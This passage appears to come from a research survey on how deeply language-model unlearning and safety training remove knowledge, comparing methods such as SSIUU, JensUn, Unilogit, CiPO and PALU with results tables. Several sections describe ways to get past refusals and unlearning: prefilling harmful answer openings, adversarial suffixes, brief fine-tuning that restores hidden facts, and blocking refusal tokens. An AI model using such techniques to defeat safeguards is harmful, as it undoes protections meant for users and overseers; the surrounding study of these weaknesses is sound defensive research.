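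Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), Ye and colleagues' method, requires no further training. It finds the pattern of activity that a name such as "Stephen King" produces in one layer, then edits that layer's weights so that the pattern leads to the representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump. The edit takes seconds and is designed to leave other patterns alone. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROCR beat the other methods in every format, but on Mistral-7B, NPO lowered the probability of fill-in-the-blank answers more than ROCR did. ROCR changes what the name leads to and doesn't target the stored facts about King's books, so a model could do well across formats and still contain hidden knowledge.

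### Neurons that suppress an answer

A model's output can't show whether unlearning removed a fact or suppressed it. Suppose the log-odds of "Carrie" are −2.2 when the model is guessing, and the neurons carrying the fact add 4.4. The total is 2.2, or a probability of 0.90. Removing those neurons' contribution lowers the probability to 0.10. Leaving it in place and training other neurons to contribute −4.4 has the same effect. Per-token KL is 1.76 in both cases. If later training halves the suppression, the probability rises to 0.50 in the model that suppressed the fact but stays at 0.10 in the model that lost it.

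Yang and colleagues looked for such suppressors by estimating each neuron's influence on the answer. They multiply the neuron's activation h by the gradient of the answer's probability P:

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

A neuron with positive influence supports the answer, and one with negative influence works against it. When several methods were used to unlearn facts about celebrities from Llama-3.2-3B, negative influence generally grew by more than positive influence shrank. The neurons that began working against the answer were mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

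Measuring how neurons influence the answer's probability, P, gives good evidence of suppression but weaker evidence about erasure. The gradient of P is proportional to P, so if the answer becomes very improbable, the measured positive influence will shrink even if the supporting neurons haven't changed. A fall in positive influence therefore needs confirmation from another test.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss. At each step, it finds the weights with a negative influence on the forgotten answers and penalises the squared change in that influence since the previous step:

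total loss = unlearning loss + λ × Σ (influence now − influence one step earlier)²

This penalizes building suppressors to lower the answer's probability, so training has to reduce the positive support instead. With λ at 0.0001, the unlearned facts about celebrities remained easy to recover, and from 0.01 upward the model began to lose other knowledge. The penalty also requires second derivatives, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be a burden for very large models.

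SSIUU also avoided a side effect of suppression, which can push the true answer below chance. In predictions read from intermediate layers 18–27, a model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss ranked the true answer above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a rate this far below it means the model still carries information about the true answer. With SSIUU, the rate was close to 50%.

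### Brief retraining

Retraining can expose suppressed knowledge by disrupting the mechanisms that suppress it. An auditor briefly fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model, then tests it on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. If the model can now recall those facts, it can't have learned them from the new examples.

Yang and colleagues retrained the unlearned model in two ways. In one, they used 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested the model on the rest. In the other, they used 1,000 unrelated instruction-following examples. Each test question had three options, and the unlearned model had answered every question wrongly, so all scores started at zero. The table gives the highest accuracy Llama-3.2-3B reached during retraining, in percent.

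| | After 10% of the forgotten questions | After 30% | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 73 | 17 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 48 | 55 | 33 |
| DPO | 32 | 47 | 15 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 14 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A model that guessed again would get a third of these questions right. So the 68% for gradient ascent is real recovery, but the results after unrelated training are not, although Yang and colleagues interpret them as recovery. The one clear exception is in their other model, Qwen-2.5-3B, where gradient ascent reached 64% after unrelated training. The forget set has only about 33 questions, and the test uses only some of them, so small differences between methods mean little.

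On TOFU, training the unlearned models on 10% of the forget set brought overlap with the correct answers back to 87% for DPO and 88% for RMU, close to the original model's 90%. SSIUU reached 32%. Training on unrelated data barely raised any method above 20%, the overlap expected from randomly mismatched answers. In that test, SSIUU did slightly worse than two of the other methods. The tables don't include a model trained without the forget set, so it isn't clear how much of SSIUU's 32% is recovered knowledge and how much is TOFU's phrasing, relearned from the 10% sample.

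*PrivUn* includes that control. It trained Llama-3.2-3B on personal details from a public archive of Enron's company emails, then applied 19 unlearning methods. It then tried to recover the details in three ways: by asking directly, by adding examples of similar answers to the prompt, and by fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table shows the percentage of details recovered when the unlearning methods had access to a fifth of the private data.

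| | Asked directly | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Retrained model | 0.02 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 |
| Refusal tuning | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |

For 15 of the 19 methods, the leak rate after fine-tuning was more than 50 percentage points higher than the rate for direct questions. *PrivUn* presents this gap as a sign of shallow forgetting, but the original model has a gap of 46 points without any unlearning. Five of the 15 methods, including refusal tuning, had hidden very little, since their models still leaked 12% to 17% of the details in response to direct questions, close to the original rate. The other ten did go from a low rate before fine-tuning to a high one afterwards.

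It is more informative to compare recovery after fine-tuning with both baselines:

share still recoverable = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

For gradient ascent, this is (54.3 − 13.1) / (60.6 − 13.1), or about 87%. The model almost never gave the details when asked, but it still had most of what fine-tuning could recover from the original model.

DPO's results are the closest to what a shallow change in output should produce. The DPO-trained model never gave a detail when asked directly, but adding a few examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, made it give details as often as the original model. DPO trains the model toward a refusal, and the examples presumably made refusing less likely. NPO doesn't train toward a refusal, and the same examples recovered almost none of the details. Recovering them took fine-tuning, so they were hidden in some other way.

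*PrivUn* also tested birth dates and birthplaces from TOFU. Refusal tuning worked much better on these facts, and the model gave no correct answers to direct questions. But 27% of the targeted facts returned after fine-tuning, compared with only 2% for the retrained model.

RMU looks excellent in the Enron results but poor in those from Yang and colleagues, probably because it damaged the model's general abilities in the Enron tests. In *PrivUn*, RMU cut the score on ordinary questions about news articles from 27.4 to 8.4, and a model that can answer few questions won't output many email addresses either. Yang and colleagues used settings that preserved most other knowledge, and the forgotten facts came back.

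Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, went further, unlearning until the model broke down. They applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, in one round or up to 100 successive rounds, then retrained it briefly. Each cell gives accuracy on the forget set, then on the retain set.

| | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
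| Gradient ascent, one round | 78.9 / 65.5 | 60.3 / 50.9 | 76.9 / 65.5 |
| Random labels, 100 gentle rounds | 78.9 / 65.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 80.5 / 65.3 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 aggressive rounds | 78.9 / 65.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |

In the first row, retraining used the whole forget set, and accuracy on that set recovered, as expected. Accuracy on the retain set also recovered, which is more informative because the retraining data didn't include that text.

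The second row is probably the most extreme case of passing the depth test but failing this one, since brief retraining restored everything even though accuracy had been near zero. At that accuracy, the model can hardly have predicted any of the text as it did before, so per-token KL would be high at almost every position.

In the third row, the loss lasted, but the model lost the rest of its knowledge too. Xu, Liu and colleagues use the term "irreversible forgetting" only for lasting loss confined to the forget set. None of their published results for Yi-6B meet that definition, because wherever accuracy on the forget set stayed near zero, accuracy on the retain set did too.

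### Comparing internal representations

Representation tests compare two models' internal activations at the same layer on the same inputs. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the activations have the same geometry and falls toward 0 as they become unrelated.

*PrivUn* found that after NPO, CKA with the original model stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped sharply. NPO had mostly changed the last few layers, which could explain why fine-tuning recovered so much. RMU reduced CKA to 0.83 at layer 20, but it also caused the damage described above.

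The same paper proposes moving the model's activations, from a chosen layer onward, closer to those of the base model, which never saw the emails. Starting at layer 20 reduced recovery after fine-tuning to 34% on the targeted data and kept the score on ordinary questions at 27.7. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left recovery at nearly 50%. Even with the best setting, recovery was well above the retrained model's 13%.

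Xu, Liu and colleagues found the same connection between layers and recovery. CKA had stayed near 1 in the models that retraining restored, and had fallen sharply in the deep layers of those it didn't. They explain that small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's predictions without disturbing its underlying features. Retraining restored those features about equally well whether the text came from the forget set, the retain set or an unrelated source.

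CKA is too coarse to show whether a model has lost a particular fact. It summarises the geometry of a whole layer, and one birthplace accounts for very little of that, so a model could lose the birthplace with a CKA of 0.98 or keep it with a CKA of 0.83. CKA is more useful for explaining a recovery result than for replacing one. When a retrained model exists, a better choice is the patching score from Lee and colleagues, which measures how much of a specific fact each layer carries.

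### Reading the results together

In the table, "original" and "retrained" mean close to that model's result on the same test.

| | Shallow output change | Hidden knowledge | Real loss | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at the knowledge token | Low | High | High where the retrained model's is | High |
| Fact after a correct start | Original | Low | Retrained | Low |
| Other formats | Often original | Low in some or all | Retrained in all | Low in all |
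| Sampled replies that attempt an answer | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong | As often correct as the retrained model's | Wrong or garbled |
| Untrained facts after brief retraining | Return | Return | No more than in the retrained model | May or may not return |
| Representations | Little change before the last layers | Fact still detectable, or suppressors present | Fact no more detectable than in the retrained model | Large changes throughout |
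| Same tests on retained facts | Normal | Normal | Normal | Poor |

The first two rows are enough to identify shallow output change. Distinguishing hidden knowledge from real loss requires both the format and retraining tests, because hidden knowledge may show up in only one of them. For example, a model can fail to produce a fact in every format the evaluator tries, then recover it after fine-tuning. This might happen with an unlearning method that redirects a name. One clear recovery is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than several failures to find the fact are of real loss, provided that the retrained model doesn't recover it too.

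No finite set of tests can prove that a model has lost the knowledge. The evaluator may have missed a prompt format that recovers it or stopped retraining too early, so the finding should state how much data and training the audit used. The audit also needs a comparison with a model trained without the forgotten data, because a modest recovery rate could come from guessing. It should also test facts the model was meant to retain, since otherwise a damaged model could be mistaken for one that has forgotten only the target facts.

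### The order of earlier training

The same unlearning procedure can produce different depths in two models that learned the same things in a different order. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, first prove a version of this for linear models. Train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then apply gradient ascent to both with the same forget set. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights beforehand, the difference after t steps is

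Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the forget set and the step size. Along the directions that the forget set covers, every step multiplies the difference by more than one. At 10% growth per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions eventually move so far apart that they can't both match the same retrained model.

The theorem covers gradient ascent without a retain loss, which is well known for tending to diverge, so the experiments matter more. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models in four stages, varied when one stage took place, and then unlearned that stage. In nearly every case, unlearning was slowest when it immediately followed that stage. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of the unwanted replies fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when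 it had learned them last.

A smaller experiment examined the depth of forgetting. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on three kinds of reply to 40 harmful requests: a refusal and two differently worded openings that comply. They trained in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal, which they call deep forgetting.

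This experiment tested wordings, not facts, on a single small model, so it doesn't establish that early facts are easier to erase. It does show that the method alone doesn't determine how far forgetting spreads, so a depth result for NPO on one model may not hold on another.

It also raises a doubt about TOFU, because evaluators usually teach a model the fictitious authors and unlearn some of them straight afterwards. That order made unlearning slowest and, in the small experiment, superficial. A fact from pretraining might be easier to unlearn deeply because many later stages of training followed it, but it also appeared far more often in training, which might make it harder. Evaluators therefore have to test a particular model to find out how deep its forgetting goes.

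## Training the change to persist through the answer

If unlearning has changed only the start of a reply, the obvious remedy is to train on the rest of it. Qi and colleagues did this for safety training, and their recipe is simple enough to adapt to a forget set. Some unlearning methods set a target at every token position. With any of these methods, the model may stop predicting the fact or may only learn to break off before stating it, and per-token KL can be similar in both cases.

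### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues train the model on "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that it continues with the refusal. The resulting text might begin the first step of some instructions and then break off with "I cannot fulfill your request".

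The training minimises

α · E[ −log P(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

where x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the response the model gave to it before this training. The second term preserves ordinary behaviour, and α is 0.2. Half the time k is 0, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The first term scores only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful tokens that precede it.

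Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, on 256 of these triplets for ten epochs. Any particular length from 1 to 100 would have come up only about 13 times. Even so, the fine-tuning greatly increased the KL divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. The model also resisted several attacks better. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on HEx-PHI.

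| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Many sampling settings tried, worst reply kept | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |

The training made the model only slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

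The largest improvements came on the attacks that most resemble the training data, and the 40-token test was well within the trained range. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested beyond that range by giving Gemma-2-9B-IT 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Across four sets of harmful requests, the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%. They interpret this to mean that the failure has only moved later in the answer. For unlearning, a refusal that weakens after several hundred tokens would matter if the model were reciting a chapter, but hardly at all if it were giving a one-sentence answer.

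Their fine-tuning result is more worrying. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% when its answer was started with 100 harmful tokens. Qi and colleagues had found better resistance to harmless fine-tuning, but they tested a different model and, as far as their description shows, did not supply a harmful start. Both results could hold if later training weakens refusals deep in an answer before it weakens those at the start.

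### A recovery example for a forgotten fact

For the Stephen King question, a recovery example would start the reply with "Stephen King's first published novel is" and train the model to continue with "I don't know the answer." Other examples would end the supplied text after "Stephen" or after "first". The retain set would need complete sentences of the same form about other novelists, so that the model doesn't learn to break off every sentence about a first novel.

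k would also have to be sampled differently, since a TOFU answer may be far shorter than 100 tokens. The seven-word answer about King has six possible cuts before the title. If k is 0 half the time and otherwise uniform from 1 to 6, only one example in twelve trains the model at the position of "Carrie".

Qi and colleagues tested recovery examples on harmful requests only, and it isn't established whether anyone has tested them for unlearning. The likely effect on per-token KL can still be worked out. Suppose training succeeds, and at the position of "Carrie" the model now starts a refusal 90% of the time. Suppose also that it keeps the same preferences among all the other continuations. With invented probabilities:

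| Next word | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrie" | 0.90 | 0.091 |
| "I" | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.09 | 0.009 |

KL(unlearned ‖ original) is 3.82 here, more than twice the 1.76 in the earlier example of a model that had lost a fact. Yet this model hasn't lost anything, because "Carrie" has a probability of 0.91 among the continuations that aren't refusals, both before and after unlearning.

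So a refusal that persists through the answer can pass the KL test without any forgetting. The divergence can be split to reveal this:

D_t = KL(refuse or continue) + (1 − u) · KL(continuations only)

where u is the unlearned model's probability of starting a refusal at that position. The last term compares the two models after removing the refusal words from both distributions and rescaling the rest. In the example the first term is 3.82 and the second is zero. An evaluator who reports only the sum can't tell a model that interrupts itself from one that no longer knows the title. The split does require a list of the words that can start a refusal, and a model might break off in a way the list doesn't cover.

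The interruption would still protect against ordinary users. In the earlier example of shallow unlearning, 0.9% of freely sampled replies contained the title. If the model also breaks off 90% of the time at each later word, the rate falls to about one reply in 100 million. A user who supplied the first six words would get the title 9% of the time instead of 90%. But anyone who runs the model themselves can forbid "I" as the next word and get "Carrie" 91% of the time. Whether the interruption counts as a success depends on whether the aim was to withhold the title from users or to remove it from the model.

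### A staged curriculum

Recovery examples change the training data, while Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, change the order of the data and the reference model used in training. Their results also come from safety training. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had their built-in refusals removed, and trained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses.

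Their method, Staged-Competence, first ranks the pairs by difficulty. The untrained model answers each request, and a pair counts as easy if that answer is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training then runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within each stage, the pool of eligible pairs grows from easy to hard. After each stage, the current model replaces the reference model in the DPO loss.

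To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues fed 200 unsafe responses to the models and computed

suppression at t = log P(token t | before training) − log P(token t | after training)

Averaged over the three models, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under Staged-Competence. This means a typical token became about 27 times less likely under standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely under Staged-Competence. Suppression tracks only the probability of the token that appears in the text, so it isn't KL divergence.

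Standard DPO's 3.3 is itself a 27-fold reduction deep into the response, so its effect reaches past the opening tokens, even though Kumar and colleagues present their method as a cure for shallow training. DPO's loss covers the unwanted response as well as the refusal, which fits this result.

Replacing the reference model could matter for unlearning because it restores the weight by which DPO multiplies each update. This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model's preference for the safe response grows relative to the reference. With the β of 0.1 that Kumar and colleagues used, it falls to 0.018 once the log-probability margin has grown by 40. A new reference resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5.

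NPO has a similar weight. In the earlier calculation with β = 1, a collapse in the probability of "Stephen" cut NPO's pull on "Carrie" from 0.10 to 0.002. Making the current model the new reference would restore it to 0.10. But the shrinking weight also keeps NPO from turning into gradient ascent, so frequent resets could bring back the gibberish. This is an inference from the two losses. The safety results don't show that resets were the main cause of the improvement. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, standard DPO left 23.5% of replies harmful and Staged-Competence left 9.9%. A staged version with new references but random order within stages left about 19%, and a version with a growing pool but a fixed reference left about 14%.

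Deeper suppression did not prevent all harmful answers. When an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B but only from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama-3-8B. A model can avoid the exact wording of an unsafe response and write another with the same content. DPO only compares responses, so it does not require the model to lose the underlying knowledge. In the Enron experiments, it hid private details without removing them.

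The models mostly kept their general ability. Their scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense were within about 3 points of those from standard DPO, and they almost never refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

### Intervening while the model writes

Any-Depth Alignment, proposed by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, works without training the model. Chat models receive a short sequence of marker tokens, the assistant header, just before each reply, and safety training teaches them to refuse harmful requests immediately after it. The researchers found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model refuse there too.

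One version of the method pauses the reply at regular intervals, inserts the header in a side copy of the text and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. The other version reads the model's internal activations at the inserted header, without generating extra text, and applies a linear classifier trained beforehand to separate harmful from harmless conversations.

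When 500 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the first version raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusal rate from nearly zero to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests. The classifier version reached at least 99.7% on all four sets. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of cases at a depth of 100 tokens, while recovery training failed at that depth after 50 steps.

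Any-Depth Alignment does not remove stored knowledge, which limits it as a remedy for shallow unlearning. It leaves the weights unchanged, so per-token KL between the protected and unprotected model is zero at every position of the answer meant to be forgotten. Anyone who has the weights can run them without the checks, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits systems where the operator controls how the model runs.

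The inserted header also wouldn't transfer directly to unlearning, because it works only where the model has already learned to refuse, as with bombs and malware, and the title of a novel doesn't trigger a refusal. An operator would first have to tune the model to refuse questions about King, or train a classifier to recognise the forbidden topic. If the checks came every 25 tokens, as in the tests against adversarial prompts, a reply about King's first novel would also be over before the first check.

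Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that recovery training makes models refuse many harmless requests. Their figures for Gemma show no such effect. The recovery-trained model refused 12.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary one. They report more unnecessary refusals on Llama-2, so the effect seems to vary by model.

### JensUn: a refusal as long as the answer

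The methods so far come from safety work, but JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, is an unlearning method. It sets a target for every token position in the forgotten answer by repeating the phrase "No idea" and cutting the result to the answer's length. If each word were one token, the target for the seven-word answer about King would be "No idea No idea No idea No".

The forget loss for one question is

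Σ over t of JSD( P(next token | x, target tokens before t) ‖ target token t )

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the target distribution puts all its probability on one token. The retain loss uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions on retain-set answers close to the original model's.

Singh and colleagues chose this divergence for the way training begins. If q is the probability of the target token, they prove that the total size of the gradient on the logits is

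2(1 − q) for KL(target ‖ model)

q(1 − q) · ln((1 + q)/q) for JSD

The original model hardly ever answers "No idea", so q starts near zero. At q = 0.001, the KL gradient is almost 2, its maximum, and the JSD gradient is 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient yet, because the model still matches the original. Training with KL therefore starts with a large change that the retain loss doesn't oppose, and Singh and colleagues observed an early loss of quality from which the model didn't recover. With JSD, the gradient grows to about 0.3 when q is around a third, and by then the retain loss has a gradient too. The drawback of JSD is that training starts slowly, and it would start even more slowly if the original model were less likely to give the target answer.

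The main test used LPF, a new dataset about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, with 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. A fact counted as forgotten only if Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed on all 15 paraphrases of the question, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. The last column gives accuracy on the forgotten questions after the unlearned model was fine-tuned on the retain set.

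| | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Win rate against original | Forget accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 | – |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 2 | 46.8 | 0.22 | 53 |
| KL in place of JSD | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 59.1 | 0.37 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 23 |

JensUn's results are strong for a method that trains the model to refuse. Training for 400 steps instead of 200 reduced the final figure from 23% to 3% without lowering the quality of the model's responses. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two of the five subjects. Accuracy on the other three reached 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

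The main results don't show how far into the old answer the change reaches, because they don't include KL by position or a test that supplies the start of the correct answer. Every term in the forget loss conditions on earlier words of "No idea No idea", never on "Stephen King's first published novel is". The loss is as long as the forgotten answer, but it has no term for the probability of "Carrie" in that sentence. As with refusal tuning, any change to that probability has to come through shared weights.

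LPF can't easily test whether forgetting reaches past the first tokens, because its answers are dates, names and places. If the model would normally reply with just the date, replacing the first token with "No" replaces the fact as well. A better test would supply "The Battle of Talas took place in the year" and measure the probability of "751". If that probability stayed close to the original model's, JensUn would have produced an unusually durable refusal. If it fell to the level of a plausible guess, the change would have spread through the shared weights to a context the loss doesn't cover.

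The results on RWKU give some reason to expect the second outcome. Fill-in-the-blank items supply part of the sentence around a fact, and JensUn reduced worst-case accuracy on them from 91.0% to 16.3% in Phi-3 Mini, while refusal tuning reduced it only to 89.1%. But JensUn also lowered accuracy on the retained fill-in-the-blank items from 59.6% to 40.8%, so part of the first drop probably comes from broader damage to the model. The damage was milder on LPF, where only 4.2% of 4,000 replies to related questions contained an unwanted refusal or broken text.

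### Unilogit: lowering the true token at every position

Unilogit takes the more direct route of training on the forgotten answer itself. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, feed the model the old answer with teacher forcing and, at each position, construct a target in which the true token is no likelier than a word picked at random from the vocabulary. They leave the other tokens' logits alone and replace the true token's logit with

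ln( Σ exp(h_i) / (|V| − 1) )

where the sum runs over the logits h_i of all the other tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. After conversion into probabilities, the true token has exactly 1/|V|. If the model gives "Carrie" 0.90, a rival title 0.05 and everything else 0.05, the target gives "Carrie" about 0.000008 with a vocabulary of 128,000, and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

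UNDIAL, which inspired Unilogit, always edits the original model's predictions. Unilogit instead recomputes the target from the current model at every step, because a model partway through unlearning should already be closer to the retrained model than the original is. It then minimises KL(model ‖ target).

Unilogit's loss includes a term for "Carrie" after "Stephen King's first published novel is", no matter how unlikely the model has become to start that sentence. Switching to a refusal at that point wouldn't fully minimize the loss, because the target keeps the old proportions among all the other words. Of the methods in this section, Unilogit gives the clearest reason to expect the fact itself to change.

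Unilogit also trains the model just as directly to change words that should stay the same. "Published" gets the same target of 1/|V| after "Stephen King's first" as "Carrie" does after "is". Suppose a retrained model would give "published" a probability of 0.95 and "Carrie" 0.10. If a model reached Unilogit's target exactly and kept the retrained model's relative probabilities for all other tokens, its KL divergence from the retrained model would be about 3.0 at "published" and only 0.1 at "Carrie". Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that treating all tokens equally may not be optimal.

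The order of the arguments in the KL divergence reduces this at first. With the target held fixed, the gradient on the true token's logit is about 1.3 when the token's probability is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 0.999, so training changes near-certain filler more slowly than a less certain fact. For the same reason, a passage that the model can recite almost without error would be slow to unlearn.

Vasilev and colleagues compared the unlearned models with a retrained model on 100 forget-set samples from MUSE's news data. Unilogit had a lower average KL from the retrained model than NPO or UNDIAL. Its targets also moved closer to the retrained model during training, while UNDIAL's stayed fixed. The average covers all tokens, though, so it doesn't show how closely the models agreed on the facts.

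Unilogit's advantage is smaller in the wider results. It gave the best balance of forgetting and retained knowledge on the MUSE news data, but on RWKU, where training used no retain set, plain gradient ascent did nearly as well.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before their final answer. The trace is part of the output, so it can contain a fact the model was trained to forget even if the answer doesn't. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with questions about private details of public figures. For the table, another language model judged whether the answers were correct and how much the traces leaked. All values are percentages.

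| | Correct final answers | Leakage in the trace | Correct answers to retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Refusal in the final answer only | 5.4 | 63.5 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | 55.0 | 52.6 | 49.6 |
| RMU extended to traces | 34.9 | 45.4 | 70.4 |
| CiPO | 31.8 | 44.5 | 81.5 |

Training only the final answer to refuse almost eliminated correct answers but left most of the leakage in the trace. On a second model, a version of Qwen3-8B, leakage fell only from 87.1% to 84.8%. This is because the model writes the trace before the answer, so the trace's next-token distributions don't depend on the answer. A loss on the answer can change the trace only through shared weights.

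This reverses the usual pattern of shallow unlearning, because the start of the output stays the same and the end changes. Per-token KL on the final answer can also mislead if the evaluator scores it after the original model's trace, which probably already contains the fact. Even a retrained model could copy "Carrie" from a few lines above, so a low KL there wouldn't show that the unlearned model has retained the title. The evaluator also has to score the trace, at the first place where the fact appears.

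CiPO trains on both the trace and the answer. The original model first writes a false answer to each forget-set question, then a trace that leads to it without mentioning the true fact. After a warm-up on these texts, training proceeds in rounds where the current model answers the questions again and a preference loss makes its latest trace and answer less likely than the invented ones. Other loss terms directly raise the probability of the invented texts and preserve the model's behavior on the retain set. Because the unwanted examples come from the current model, a leak that appears in new wording is included in the next round's training.

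After CiPO, nearly a third of the final answers were still correct and the traces leaked more than half as much as before, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that CiPO removes the knowledge completely. Li and colleagues' claim about utility is better supported, since CiPO was the only method compared that didn't reduce accuracy on retained questions. DirectIDK, another refusal method, cut leakage in the trace to 24.9% but also halved that accuracy.

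More forgetting also came with severe damage on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces. The original model scored 62% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It scored zero after unlearning with any of the three refusal methods, and between 56% and 61% after unlearning with CiPO. NPO, which doesn't train on refusals, also reduced the score to zero, so refusing too often can't be the whole explanation.

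CiPO avoids refusals by training the model to produce a false answer. At the position of the fact, the model's KL divergence from the original should be high even after every refusal word is removed, because a false name has replaced the true one. A model retrained without the fact would be more likely to spread its probability over many names. This difference may not matter much for a fictitious author, but for a real person, CiPO has replaced a private fact with a false claim that the model outputs with high confidence.

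## Changing only the tokens that carry the knowledge

Training on the whole answer also suppresses words that don't carry the fact. Unilogit, for instance, pushes the model away from "published" as strongly as from "Carrie". Several recent methods change the model's predictions at the tokens that state the fact and try to leave the rest unchanged, so they no longer aim for depth along the whole answer. Of these methods, PALU trains on the fewest tokens, using only the first few of each fact.

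### Why the start of a fact might be enough

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that a model must write a few initiating tokens before it can produce a sensitive answer, so training only needs to disrupt those tokens. They are the first tokens of the fact itself, wherever it appears in the reply. In "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", the paper's method, PALU, trains the model at "Carrie" rather than at "Stephen". Per-token KL should therefore be near zero over the opening of the reply and high where the fact begins, which is the opposite of the pattern in shallow unlearning.

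Unlearning only the first token of a title is harder to get around than a refusal at the first word of the reply. A reply can reach the title through many different openings, but every reply that names the title has to write the title's first token somewhere. The probability of a longer fact is also the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.001 makes the whole fact 900 times less likely, whatever the later ones are. The later tokens of a name often need no unlearning, since a retrained model would also continue "Stephen" with "King".

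Zhai and colleagues found that sensitive tokens make up 27.5% of the answers when the task is to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, so training on the other tokens looks wasteful.

### PALU's loss

PALU needs to know where the facts are. Zhai and colleagues have a language model such as DistilBERT or GPT-4 mark the sensitive spans, and they corrected its mistakes by hand. Each token of the answer then falls into one of three groups:

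- The first N tokens of each sensitive span get the forget loss. N is 3 in the main experiments.
- Ordinary tokens get a KL penalty, KL(original ‖ unlearned), which resists any drift from the original model.
- The remaining tokens of each span get no loss term, so their positions contribute no gradient.

At a position in the first group, the forget loss is

(1/K) · Σ (z_i − c)²

where the sum runs over the K = 5,000 tokens that the original model ranked highest there, z_i is a token's current logit, and c is the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Minimising it pulls all 5,000 logits toward the same value, so that none of them stands out and entropy rises.

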